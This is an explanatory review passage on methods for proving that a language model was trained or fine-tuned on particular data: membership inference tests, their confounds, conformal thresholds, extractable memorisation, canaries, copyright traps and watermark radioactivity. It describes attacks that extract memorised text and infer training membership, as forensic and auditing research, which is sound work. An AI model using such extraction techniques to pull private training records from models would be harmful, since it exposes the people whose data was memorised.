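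Removing overlapping non-members after the split creates a new difference between the groups. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rare document that occurs twice in a collection. Deduplication removes one copy if both end up in the training set, but both stay if they end up in the test set, because the filter compares test texts only with the training set. On GitHub, so much code is shared that the files left after filtering are mostly unusual ones. It is better to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it at random, but only the developer can do this, and only before training.

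### Predictable answers

Fine-tuning datasets often contain questions with only one sensible answer, and a gap can appear simply because one dataset has a larger share of them than another. Suppose a model was trained on neither dataset, and it reproduces the reference response for every question with one sensible answer and for 2% of the others. If 30% of the questions in the suspect dataset have one sensible answer, but only 10% of those in the control dataset do, the match rates will be about 31% and 12%.

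Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model removes much of this effect. Ilić and colleagues note that when a fine-tuned model's top prediction is correct, the base model usually assigns the correct token a high probability too. Such a prediction is therefore poor evidence of membership.

Open-ended questions are safer, but models sometimes give the same answer to those as well. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examines how similar the responses of different models are. In one example, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In another, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a collection of phone cases. If one of these models had written a dataset, an investigator might have taken the other's output as a sign of copying.

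How often this happens is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original work mostly lacked a null distribution, meaning the range of similarity scores to expect if the claimed effect didn't exist. For instance, the original work didn't measure how similar people's answers to the same questions would be. The same objection applies to membership tests. A similarity of 0.9 between an output and a fine-tuning record means little until the tester knows how often an unrelated model would score as high.

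### Shared style and templates

Texts can also differ in features unrelated to their content. Meeus and colleagues examined a benchmark of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Its designers had matched the members and non-members by original publication date, between 1850 and 1910, but the word-counting classifier still had an AUC of 0.997. It relied on standard notices at the beginning and end of the files, which the library had changed over the years. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.889. The books the library put online later had less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racist terms.

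Templates are a particular problem after fine-tuning, because a model learns a repeated format quickly. For example, every reply in a bank's customer-service dataset might begin with the same greeting and end with the same legal notice. If another bank fine-tunes a model on its own replies, which follow the same industry template, that model will reproduce a large part of every reply in the first bank's dataset, and its base model won't. Both the word overlap and the change from the base model suggest copying, but the second bank never had the data. The tester can reduce this risk by deleting the standard passages before scoring.

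A rigid format can even reverse the result of a test. Like SimMIA, the earlier test ReCaLL, which uses token probabilities, adds a prefix of non-member text. This prefix should disturb the model's predictions more for members. On the school maths problems in *OLMo-Detect*, ReCaLL's AUC was 0.10, so it nearly always ranked members below non-members. The problems all have the same format, so the added non-members probably served as worked examples and improved the predictions for members.

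### Text from the same model

Developers often fine-tune on text written by another model, called the teacher. Two developers who use the same teacher can end up with very similar data without either copying the other. Suppose a company uses GPT-4o to write 10,000 replies to customers and keeps them private. A competitor uses GPT-4o to answer similar questions and fine-tunes a model on those answers. The competitor's model picks up GPT-4o's phrasing, its usual order of points and some of its mistakes, so its outputs become more similar to the first company's dataset.

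The usual comparisons don't reveal the mistake. The base model hasn't learned from GPT-4o, so the fine-tuned model's outputs will be closer to the dataset than the base model's are. If humans wrote the control texts, the fine-tuned model's outputs will also be closer to the dataset than to the controls.

The effect could be large because a model's responses tend to be similar to each other. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between responses from the same model and 0.750 between responses from different models. Most pairs of models were also more alike than the study's human respondents.

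A good control is a new set of responses that the same teacher generates to the dataset's prompts. If the suspect model is as close to the new responses as to the original ones, the teacher alone can explain the resemblance. The tester has to know which model the teacher was and still have access to it.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for identifying a suspect model's teacher by comparing the suspect model with its base model. The experiments included six models that DeepSeek had trained on outputs of its R1 model. DeepSeek's prompts were unknown, so the team substituted prompts from two other datasets. A method that works with substitute prompts detects the teacher's influence, but can't show which of the teacher's outputs a developer used.

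A test can sometimes distinguish training on a particular dataset from training on other outputs of the same teacher model. The reference-model method of Zhou and colleagues made few errors even when the non-member models had trained on the other half of the suspect dataset. One of the datasets was Alpaca, whose responses came from an OpenAI model, so its non-member models had learned from the same teacher but had not trained on the records being tested.

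### The argument that membership tests cannot prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership test, present or future, can prove that the developer of a large commercial model trained on an arbitrary text. A convincing proof needs a low false positive rate, and an outsider has no sound way to show that a test's rate is low.

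To define this rate, they imagine that a developer has collected a dataset containing the text x and then flips a coin. Depending on the result, the developer either leaves x in the dataset or removes it, and then trains the model f. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed x. The test computes a score T(f, x), such as the loss, and concludes that x was used if the score falls in a chosen range S. The false positive rate is then

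FPR = probability that T(f, x) is in S, for models f trained without x.

In this definition the text is fixed and the model varies, because training involves random choices and could have produced a different model. To estimate the rate, someone would have to train many models on the developer's data without x and count how often the test wrongly flags x. Outsiders can't do this for a model like ChatGPT because they have neither the data nor the training procedure, and training that many models would be prohibitively expensive anyway.

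Testers usually keep the one model they have and vary the text instead, counting how many known non-members the test flags. Zhang and colleagues use an invented example to show that this can give a very different answer. Suppose that half of the models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x, and the other half have a loss of 1. The loss on every other unseen text is always 1. The test flags any text with a loss below 0.5.

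If someone trained 1,000 models without x, the test would wrongly flag x for about 500 of them, so the false positive rate is 50%. But a tester who has only one of these models and runs the test on 10,000 other unseen texts will find no false positives and estimate the rate as zero. More control texts would make the tester more confident in this wrong estimate.

The example is extreme, and choosing x at random would largely solve the problem. If x is a random draw from the same population as the controls, it is no more likely to be the odd text than any of them. Zhang and colleagues accept that ranking x among such controls gives a valid error rate, averaged over the choice of text. (Conformal tests use the same idea.) In a real dispute, however, the owner chooses the texts and will naturally pick those on which the model looks most suspicious.

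A suitable population of texts is also hard to find. Texts from just after the cut-off date can serve as controls only for texts from just before it, and only if the source publishes regularly. The date may also be wrong, since OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data may be newer than the official cut-off. If the developer collected a newspaper's archive a year before the cut-off, it used none of the articles from the last month before the cut-off, and a test on those articles would miss the use of the older ones.

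Maini and colleagues suggested comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts. Even if the drafts are equally good, this fails because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so the first book could equally have been about a boy called Leo Osborne. A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages but removes every excerpt from the books. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version with "Leo Osborne" in it, because the remaining pages contain many references to Harry Potter.

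The choice of name was random, so the two versions were equally good candidates beforehand. But a fair comparison would require someone to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne in every article, review and fan page, and train the model again. Owners can avoid the problem by adding canaries or watermarks before publication. Zhang and colleagues also accept word-for-word extraction of a long passage as proof, since a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

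The argument is a convincing objection to precise claims, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation. But an unexplained gap is still weaker evidence, and it can justify asking a developer to disclose its data even without a reliable error rate.

### Does the argument apply to fine-tuned models?

Researchers can measure a test's false positive rate by fine-tuning a model on data they control. Zhang and colleagues argue that the result holds only for that model and that data. Chen and colleagues' findings support this caution. In 4,860 experiments per test on the Pile, they found that the best threshold changed with subject area and model size.

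However, fine-tuning takes little enough compute that an outsider can repeat it, which weakens the main step of the argument. If the base model is public, the tester can fine-tune 100 copies of it on similar data without x, using different records and a different random order each time, and run the test on x after each run. In the invented example, the test would flag x in about 50 of the 100 models, which would make the problem obvious. If the test flags x in none of them, the FPR is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 models, again with none flagged.

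These limits depend on how closely the substitute data resembles the developer's. The null hypothesis concerns the developer's own fine-tuning data with x removed, which the tester doesn't have. Suppose GPT-4o wrote x, the developer fine-tuned on other GPT-4o replies, and the tester's 100 models were trained on replies written by people. None of the 100 will come as close to x as the suspect model does, so the tester will be confident, but wrong, in accusing the developer of using x. Substitute data is safer if it has the same teacher, template, subject and period as x. The training method also matters, because models fine-tuned with LoRA may score differently from fully fine-tuned ones.

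The objection about publication is also weaker for fine-tuning. A base model trained on the fan pages is already more likely to produce "Harry Potter" than "Leo Osborne", so comparing with the base model removes most of that difference. The objection hardly applies to medical notes or internal support records, because few people outside the organisation have read or quoted them. It still applies if the fine-tuning data contains quotations or discussions of the text. And the experiment with Murakami's novels showed that fine-tuning on one author can make a model reproduce passages by other authors that it learned in pretraining.

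Distribution shift can produce a gap even when the tester compares the fine-tuned model with its base model. Fine-tuning on Biden-era press titles should make other Biden-era titles more probable, with a smaller effect on Trump-era titles. The unused Biden-era titles would then show a larger change from the base model than the Trump-era titles, although fine-tuning used neither. The tester therefore still needs controls from the same source as the suspect texts.

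Many developers don't disclose which base model they fine-tuned, or never released it. A related public model can replace it in the comparison, but the two may have had different pretraining data, which could cause a gap.

A court or an auditor with access to the developer's fine-tuning data could run the experiment exactly as Zhang and colleagues define it, by removing x and repeating the fine-tuning with the same settings, but anyone with that access can just search the data for x.

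## How similar must an output be to count as evidence?

No single degree of similarity is enough evidence in every case. Researchers have used a BERTScore of 0.95, an exact match of 50 tokens and a generation probability of 0.001 as cut-offs. How often a text that was not used in training reaches such a cut-off depends on the model, the kind of text and the prompt.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set a new threshold for each test, using what they call a matched comparison. The tester scores known non-members by the same procedure as the candidate texts, and claims memorisation only for candidates that score higher than nearly all of the non-members. The non-members should have the same source, format and length as the candidates.

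### The conformal test

A conformal test ranks the candidate's score among the scores of N controls. The p-value of a candidate x is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as x) / (N + 1).

Suppose a tester has 99 controls, and the score is the probability that the model continues a prefix with the true suffix. If two controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 3/100, or 0.03. If none do, p is 0.01, the lowest possible value. For a false positive rate of 5%, the tester claims memorisation when p is at most 0.05, which means the candidate must exceed the fifth-highest control score.

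The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if the candidate were a non-member, nobody could tell its score from the 99 control scores in a shuffled list. Each rank from 1 to 100 would then be equally likely, so the candidate would have a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any score, however the scores are distributed.

The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. With 99 controls, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, so a false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

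The 5% false positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. One set may contain unusually few high-scoring texts, which makes the threshold too low. If the controls are independent draws, the true false positive rate of a 5% threshold set with 99 controls is between about 1.7% and 10% in 95% of cases. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate a range of 0.03% to 0.2%.

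The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so false claims add up when a tester checks many texts. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of claims that are false. With 1,000 candidates and a limit of 10%, for example, the tester can claim the 50 candidates with the lowest p-values if the 50th-lowest is at most 50 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.005. Cooper and colleagues say this would work with their p-values if the scores have no ties and the non-members are independent, but they don't try it. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) has the same goal and also calibrates its test on the scores of non-members.

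### Long and short matches

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose developers published its training data. The members were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued with the most probable token at every step. The table shows how often it reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

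| Suffix length | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the lowest false positive rate that the 5,000 controls can support for an exact match. It corresponds to 91 reproduced controls at 10 tokens and one at 50 tokens.

A 50-token match is stronger evidence of membership than a 10-token match, even though 10-token matches are ten times as common among members. Among members, 10-token matches occur at only about four times the floor rate, while 50-token matches occur at about 18 times the floor rate. If one in ten of the tested texts is a member, the precision formula from the first section implies that 31% of the 10-token matches come from members, compared with 67% of the 50-token matches. The true difference is probably larger, because the one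 control reproduced at 50 tokens contained text from before the cut-off.

Longer matches are stronger evidence because small differences in per-token probability multiply. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised text a probability of 0.97 and each token of an unseen text 0.7. The memorised text is then about 26 times as likely to come out exactly over 10 tokens, and about 12 million times as likely over 50. The same reasoning supports Cooper's objection to the book-coverage figure in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which counts matches of only five words.

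Cooper and colleagues also scored the suffixes by their probability under random sampling, which detects memorisation that an exact match misses. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, they needed a threshold of 0.95 for 10-token suffixes but only 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. The share of members above the threshold, minus the false positive rate, was 1.06% at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50. The longer suffixes therefore revealed more memorisation, even though the model reproduced fewer of them.

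If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the tester makes false claims. The tester can also miss memorisation because some controls are members, which sets the threshold too high. The team found that 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text. Removing them raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where the threshold is the highest control score.

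### Prompts that raise every score

Even a long match is not evidence if the prompt contains the matching text. Cooper and colleagues asked the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50-token passages word for word. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 members and 70.6% of 3,000 non-members. A tester who tried only the members might report massive extraction, but the non-member controls raise the threshold to the level of the members' scores, which leaves no grounds for that claim.

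Some serious methods have a milder form of this problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a text counts as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt contained several of the remark's words. Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the success criterion to get reliable results even for Gretzky, so the experiment suggests that the method can mislead but doesn't measure how often.

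Ordinary changes to the prompt can also affect whether a passage meets a cut-off. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured the probability of 32-token suffixes from 50,000 web passages, with and without another document in front of the prefix. Adding the document often moved passages across the study's cut-off if they were close to it, but almost never if they were far from it. The number of passages above the cut-off usually fell, although some passages rose above it.

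A tester who tries ten prompts on each candidate and keeps the best score must do the same for each control. Otherwise the candidates will score higher simply because the tester tried more prompts on them.

### Thresholds for individual books

A publisher may want to know about one particular book, which isn't a random draw from any population. For this case, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold using a newer book by the same author, as in the *Da Vinci Code* example from the first section. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, scoring every 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. The threshold was the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. Coverage is the share of the older book in passages that score above the threshold.

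| Book | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | – |

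These thresholds are very low because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A threshold of 10⁻²⁷ corresponds to an average probability of about 0.29 per token, and 10⁻²¹ to about 0.38. The last column shows that most of the coverage doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

The team first removed quotations from the newer books, because a single famous one could push the threshold close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorisation in the older book. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. The team used Claude to trace the highest-scoring passages to earlier sources online, and a person checked each one before removing it. The team left quotations in the older books, so some of the coverage may be text that the model learned elsewhere.

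*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in the training data like the other three, but only one of its passages exceeded the threshold. Its scores were otherwise indistinguishable from those of Finder's newer novel.

Unlike the Wikipedia thresholds, the book thresholds have no known false positive rate. Neighbouring passages overlap, so they aren't independent, and one control book can't show how much the highest score varies from book to book. A more predictable newer novel might have produced a higher threshold. Sometimes no close control exists. For the Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, there is no new work by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare against, so a tester would have to use other mysteries and say that the match is loose.

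The thresholds also vary greatly between models. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the threshold was 10⁻²⁴ with the 70-billion-parameter model and 10⁻³⁶ with the 8-billion-parameter version. So a tester can't reuse a threshold from another model, even one from the same family.

### Memorised but not extractable

A memorised passage may practically never appear in the model's output. A passage needs a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt to have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. The memorisation threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* is only 10⁻²¹, and most of the book's memorised text falls between these two probabilities. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share of the book from 12.3% to 18.7%.

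Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a text should count as "extractably memorised" only if it meets two conditions:

1. Its score exceeds the threshold set by matched controls.
2. A fixed procedure produces it with high probability, such as 95%, within a realistic number of queries.

The second condition depends on the procedure as well as the number of queries. Beam search, using about as much compute as 20 random samples, recovered passages covering 1.8% of *The Da Vinci Code* that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed.

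The older probability cut-off of 0.001, which Cooper and colleagues used in their work on near-verbatim extraction, is a reasonable test of extraction because a passage with that probability has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000 attempts. But it is much stricter than necessary as a test of memorisation in these books.

### Can models reproduce text they never trained on?

The strongest challenge to using word-for-word output as evidence comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences whose second half each model could reproduce exactly from the first. They then deleted these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete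 up to 40% of the sequences. When they deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new models could still complete about 1%.

Cooper and colleagues reply that the deleted sequences still had near-copies in the training data, so the models had in effect trained on them. The original experiment supports this, since Liu and colleagues looked up a random handful of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other standard text that typically exists in many slightly different versions.

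The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues report that the texts a model can complete overlap heavily with its training data. They mainly criticise defining membership by shared runs of words.

The reply about near-copies is weaker against their second experiment, on fine-tuning. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each and made 2,000 damaged versions of each, for example by replacing tokens with random ones or switching the case of letters. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on these versions. Even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a text word for word after training on versions in which half the tokens were random.

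No single damaged version is within a few edits of the original, so the original would be a non-member under Cooper and colleagues' definition. But the versions together contain all of its wording, and nobody could have made them without the text. The experiment is therefore a good objection to the claim that a developer used an exact copy. Owners usually want to show that the training data contained the text in some form, and the experiment does little to challenge that claim.

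Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object on more general grounds. A suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string, and a model can also work out an answer it has never seen. Asked for 2¹⁰⁰, for instance, it might calculate all 31 digits. They propose measuring memorisation with a reference model that represents general knowledge:

memorised bits = log₂(max(p, r) / r),

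where p is the text's probability under the tested model and r its probability under the reference model. If r is 10⁻³⁰ and p is 10⁻¹⁵, the model has memorised about 50 bits of the text. If the reference model predicts the text at least as well, the result is zero.

Cooper and colleagues also answer this paper with their point about near-copies. That point doesn't address the arithmetic example, but their matched comparison does. A model that can calculate will also complete sums that weren't in its training data, so those controls will score as high as the candidate. Morris and colleagues are right that output alone proves nothing, and both methods deal with this by estimating how predictable the text would be to a model that hadn't trained on it. One method does this by comparing against another model, and the other by comparing against other texts.

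### A single oddly behaving model

The conformal test uses one model and many texts, so Zhang and colleagues' objection that a model may behave oddly on one text applies unless the tester chooses the candidate text the same way as the control texts.

Suppose a model gives one in 1,000 unseen texts an unusually high score by chance. A set of 99 controls will probably contain no such text, so a candidate that happens to be one would pass the test. A newspaper with 10,000 articles would have about ten of these even if the developer had used none of its articles. If the newspaper submits only its highest-scoring articles, they will all pass, and the p-values will be meaningless. The newspaper should therefore choose the articles before seeing any scores, or correct for having tested the whole archive.

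The books in the Llama experiment weren't chosen at random. Other training documents that quote or discuss a famous book could account for isolated passages in a model's output, but they are unlikely to account for more than half of a novel.

The same p-value formula works for the alternative described in the previous section, in which the tester trains many models without the text and ranks the suspect model's score among theirs. The formula then requires the suspect model to be exchangeable with the others.

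### Setting a threshold for fine-tuning data

Cooper and colleagues tested the method only on pretraining data, but it should also work for fine-tuning because the proof doesn't depend on the training stage.

A tester who controls the fine-tuning data can create a nearly ideal control group by removing near-copies from the whole dataset, holding out 999 records at random and fine-tuning the model on the rest. Random selection gives the held-out and training records the same chance of having appeared in pretraining. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score among the held-out records. The tester must score these records with the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning also makes unseen records more probable by teaching the model the dataset's style.

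The score could be the Error Zone score or a text-only measure such as BERTScore. In the Dolly experiment, a threshold set from held-out records could have replaced the fixed cut-off of 0.95. Many of Dolly's classification answers are very short, so the model might match at least ten of 999 held-out answers perfectly. The threshold would then be the highest possible score, so no record could exceed it. This is the right outcome, because a perfect match on a one-word answer is weak evidence of memorisation.

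Different kinds of record need separate thresholds. If one-word answers make up a tenth of the dataset and cause all the false positives, an overall false-positive rate of 1% means a 10% rate for those answers. Supporting a claim at the 1% level would take at least 99 controls for each kind of record.

Outsiders rarely have randomly held-out records to compare against, so they have to find similar texts. *OLMo-Detect* did this with public data, matching vocabulary and filtering the non-members until they shared an average of only 5.31% of their 13-token sequences with OLMo 2's training data. Perplexity then separated members from non-members with an average AUC of 0.56 for pretraining data and 0.66 for post-training data, which includes fine-tuning. Scores behave differently at each stage, so a threshold set using controls from one stage may be wrong for another.

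If the base model is available, a tester can check the controls by running the whole test on it first. The base model hasn't been fine-tuned on the candidates, so only about 1% of them should exceed a 1% threshold. If 10% do, the candidates and controls already differed before fine-tuning, and the tester needs better controls.

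## Can data owners prepare their data so that its use can be proved?

Data owners can do this if they add something random to the data before anyone trains on it. The matched comparison in the previous section needs non-members that closely resemble the candidate text, and these are hard to guarantee. An owner who draws a string at random doesn't have to search for controls, because every string that could have been drawn but wasn't is a perfect control.

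Zhang and colleagues argue that membership tests on ordinary text can't prove use, but they accept this kind of evidence. In their example, a news provider adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model later, the provider computes the model's loss on every possible number and ranks the numbers from lowest loss to highest. If the published number ranks near the top, that is evidence that the model trained on it.

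### Why an unseen string rarely ranks high

Let X be the set of possible strings and |X| their number. The owner draws x from X, with every string equally likely, and claims use if x is among the k strings with the lowest loss. If the model never trained on x, and nothing else in its training depended on the draw, the false positive rate is at most k/|X|. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any one model. However it behaves, at most k strings can rank in its top k.
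2. The draw was independent of the model, so x is equally likely to be any string in X. Its chance of being one of those k is at most k/|X|.
3. This is true of every model that the training could have produced, so it is also true on average over all of them.

There are a billion nine-digit numbers. If the provider claims use whenever the published number ranks in the top 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in a million.

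The bound assumes nothing about how the model works. A model may behave oddly on a few strings, but the owner is unlikely to have drawn one of them. The random draw guarantees exchangeability, which the conformal test in the previous section had to assume.

Scoring a billion strings takes a lot of computing, so an owner may score only a random sample of the unused ones. As in the conformal test, the size of the sample then limits how low a false positive rate the owner can claim. The owner can lower this limit by using several separately drawn strings. If the owner decides in advance to claim use only when ten strings all rank in the top tenth of their sets, the false positive rate is at most one in ten billion.

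The string must also not influence what other people write, unlike the hero's name in the Harry Potter example. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where only automated crawlers will read it.

### From canaries to copyright traps

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced such strings as a privacy test for developers and called them canaries. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. Then they computed the sentence's probability with each of the billion possible numbers. The inserted number ranked first, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

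They summarise a canary's rank as its exposure:

exposure = log₂|X| − log₂(rank).

An exposure of 10 means the canary ranks in the top 1/1,024 of the possible strings. The median for unused strings is 1, and the maximum for a nine-digit number is about 30. A high exposure doesn't mean the model will output the canary. For example, after "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, although the canary starts with 2.

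In a large training set, a canary may need many copies. Carlini and colleagues also tested the model behind Smart Compose, a Google feature that completes sentences in emails. The training data contained about a billion word sequences, and a canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea for authors and publishers. A copyright trap is a passage added to a text to reveal copying, much as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copyists. The team used Llama 2 to generate random passages and inserted them into public-domain books, one passage per book. They then helped train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, going through the books containing traps twice. The table shows how well comparing the model's loss with Llama 2's separated the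 traps from similar passages that the team had left out.

| Length of trap | AUC, 1 copy per book | AUC, 10 copies | AUC, 100 copies | AUC, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Traps were of little use unless they were long and repeated very many times. That much repetition is impractical in a novel, but a website can hide the copies from readers. The team put a trap in an invisible page element and confirmed that a standard web crawler collected it. Traps with unusual wording were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with 0.65 for the most predictable ones.

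A developer who removes repeated passages from the training data will also remove the traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes making each copy of a trap slightly different so that ordinary deduplication misses it, but acknowledges that a developer looking for traps could still find ways to delete them.

An AUC of 0.748 wouldn't prove much about any one book, and Meeus and colleagues don't bound the false positive rate. An owner could bound that rate by generating 100 traps, publishing one at random and keeping the other 99 for comparison.

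Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, built this comparison into their method. The owner uses a secret random seed to generate a string of characters and appends that string to every document in a collection. To test a model, the owner compares its loss on the string with its loss on strings from other seeds. Each document needs only one copy of the string because the copies are spread over many documents. The team also looked for naturally occurring random codes in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that appeared more than 90 times.

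### Where to put a canary in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so fewer copies of a canary should be enough. But developers often compute the loss only on the response, and the model then doesn't learn to predict a canary placed in the instruction.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on about 10,000 records of bank customers' queries, including 64 canaries whose responses contained a random four-digit code. The median exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 by 16 appearances when the query didn't contain the code, but was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when it did. In the second case, the model had learned to copy the code from the query instead of memorising it. An owner should therefore put the code only in the response.

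Exposure also depends on when the canaries appear in training and how the learning rate changes, which the owner doesn't control. With a constant learning rate, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 when all the appearances came in the first fifth of training and 13.3 when they came in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell during training, as is common, the pattern reversed, with medians of 8.8 for the first fifth and 1.3 for the last.

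A canary's exposure also depended on how often the other canaries appeared in the data. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the others also appeared four times, and 13.3 when some of the others appeared more often. An exposure of 3.4 corresponds to a false positive rate of about one in ten, and 13.3 to one in 10,000. An owner therefore can't assume that the number of copies that worked in one training run will be enough in another.

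### Hiding a mark in the choice of words

A developer can delete a canary without affecting the rest of the text, but a watermark is harder to delete because it is spread over word choices throughout the text. In a simple version, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each position. A program then writes or rewrites the text, preferring green words when several words would fit. The result reads normally, but anyone with the key can count the green words and find that they make up more than the expected half.

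A model fine-tuned on watermarked text learns some of its word choices, so its own outputs also contain slightly more "green" words, the ones the watermark favours, than chance would produce. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call this effect radioactivity.

A weak bias is detectable if the tester collects enough output. Suppose 51% of the model's words are green. In 10,000 words, that is 100 more than expected, or two standard deviations. In 100,000 words, it is 1,000 more, or over six standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in eight billion tests. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the radioactivity work, reports p-values below one in a million in some cases where only 5% of the fine-tuning data carried the watermark.

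Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Trace*, turned radioactivity into a text-only test for fine-tuning data, called TRACE. It has four steps:

1. Before publication, the owner has a language model reword every record, using a secret key and Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark. SynthID-Text runs a tournament among likely next words, and the key determines which words win. Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its original probability, so the watermark shouldn't make the text worse.
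2. The owner asks the suspect model the questions in the dataset and collects about 100,000 tokens of output.
3. An auxiliary model identifies the 40,000 tokens that were hardest to predict. The watermark can only influence a choice where several words are plausible, so the other tokens mostly add noise.
4. The owner uses the key to score these tokens. Without the watermark, the average score should be 0.5. The test converts any excess into a p-value.

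The team fine-tuned three models on watermarked datasets, using LoRA and three passes over the data. The table shows the resulting p-values.

| Dataset | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² | 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| Dolly | 8 × 10⁻³² | 0.03 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Alpaca | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 7 × 10⁻³⁶ |

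Ten of the 12 results are extremely strong, and the two weak ones come from Phi-3. The watermark also remained detectable after the team trained the Alpaca version of Llama on another dataset with 2.9 million unmarked records (p = 3 × 10⁻³⁶).

The exact p-values are less trustworthy than the large difference between marked and unmarked models. When the team tested models that had not trained on the watermarked data, none of the 12 p-values was below 0.05, but six were 0.98 or higher. If the p-values were accurate, only about one in 50 should be that high. The formula treats every token as independent, but models repeat phrases, and the key gives a repeated phrase the same score each time. The error made false accusations less likely in this check, but it could make them more likely with a different key.

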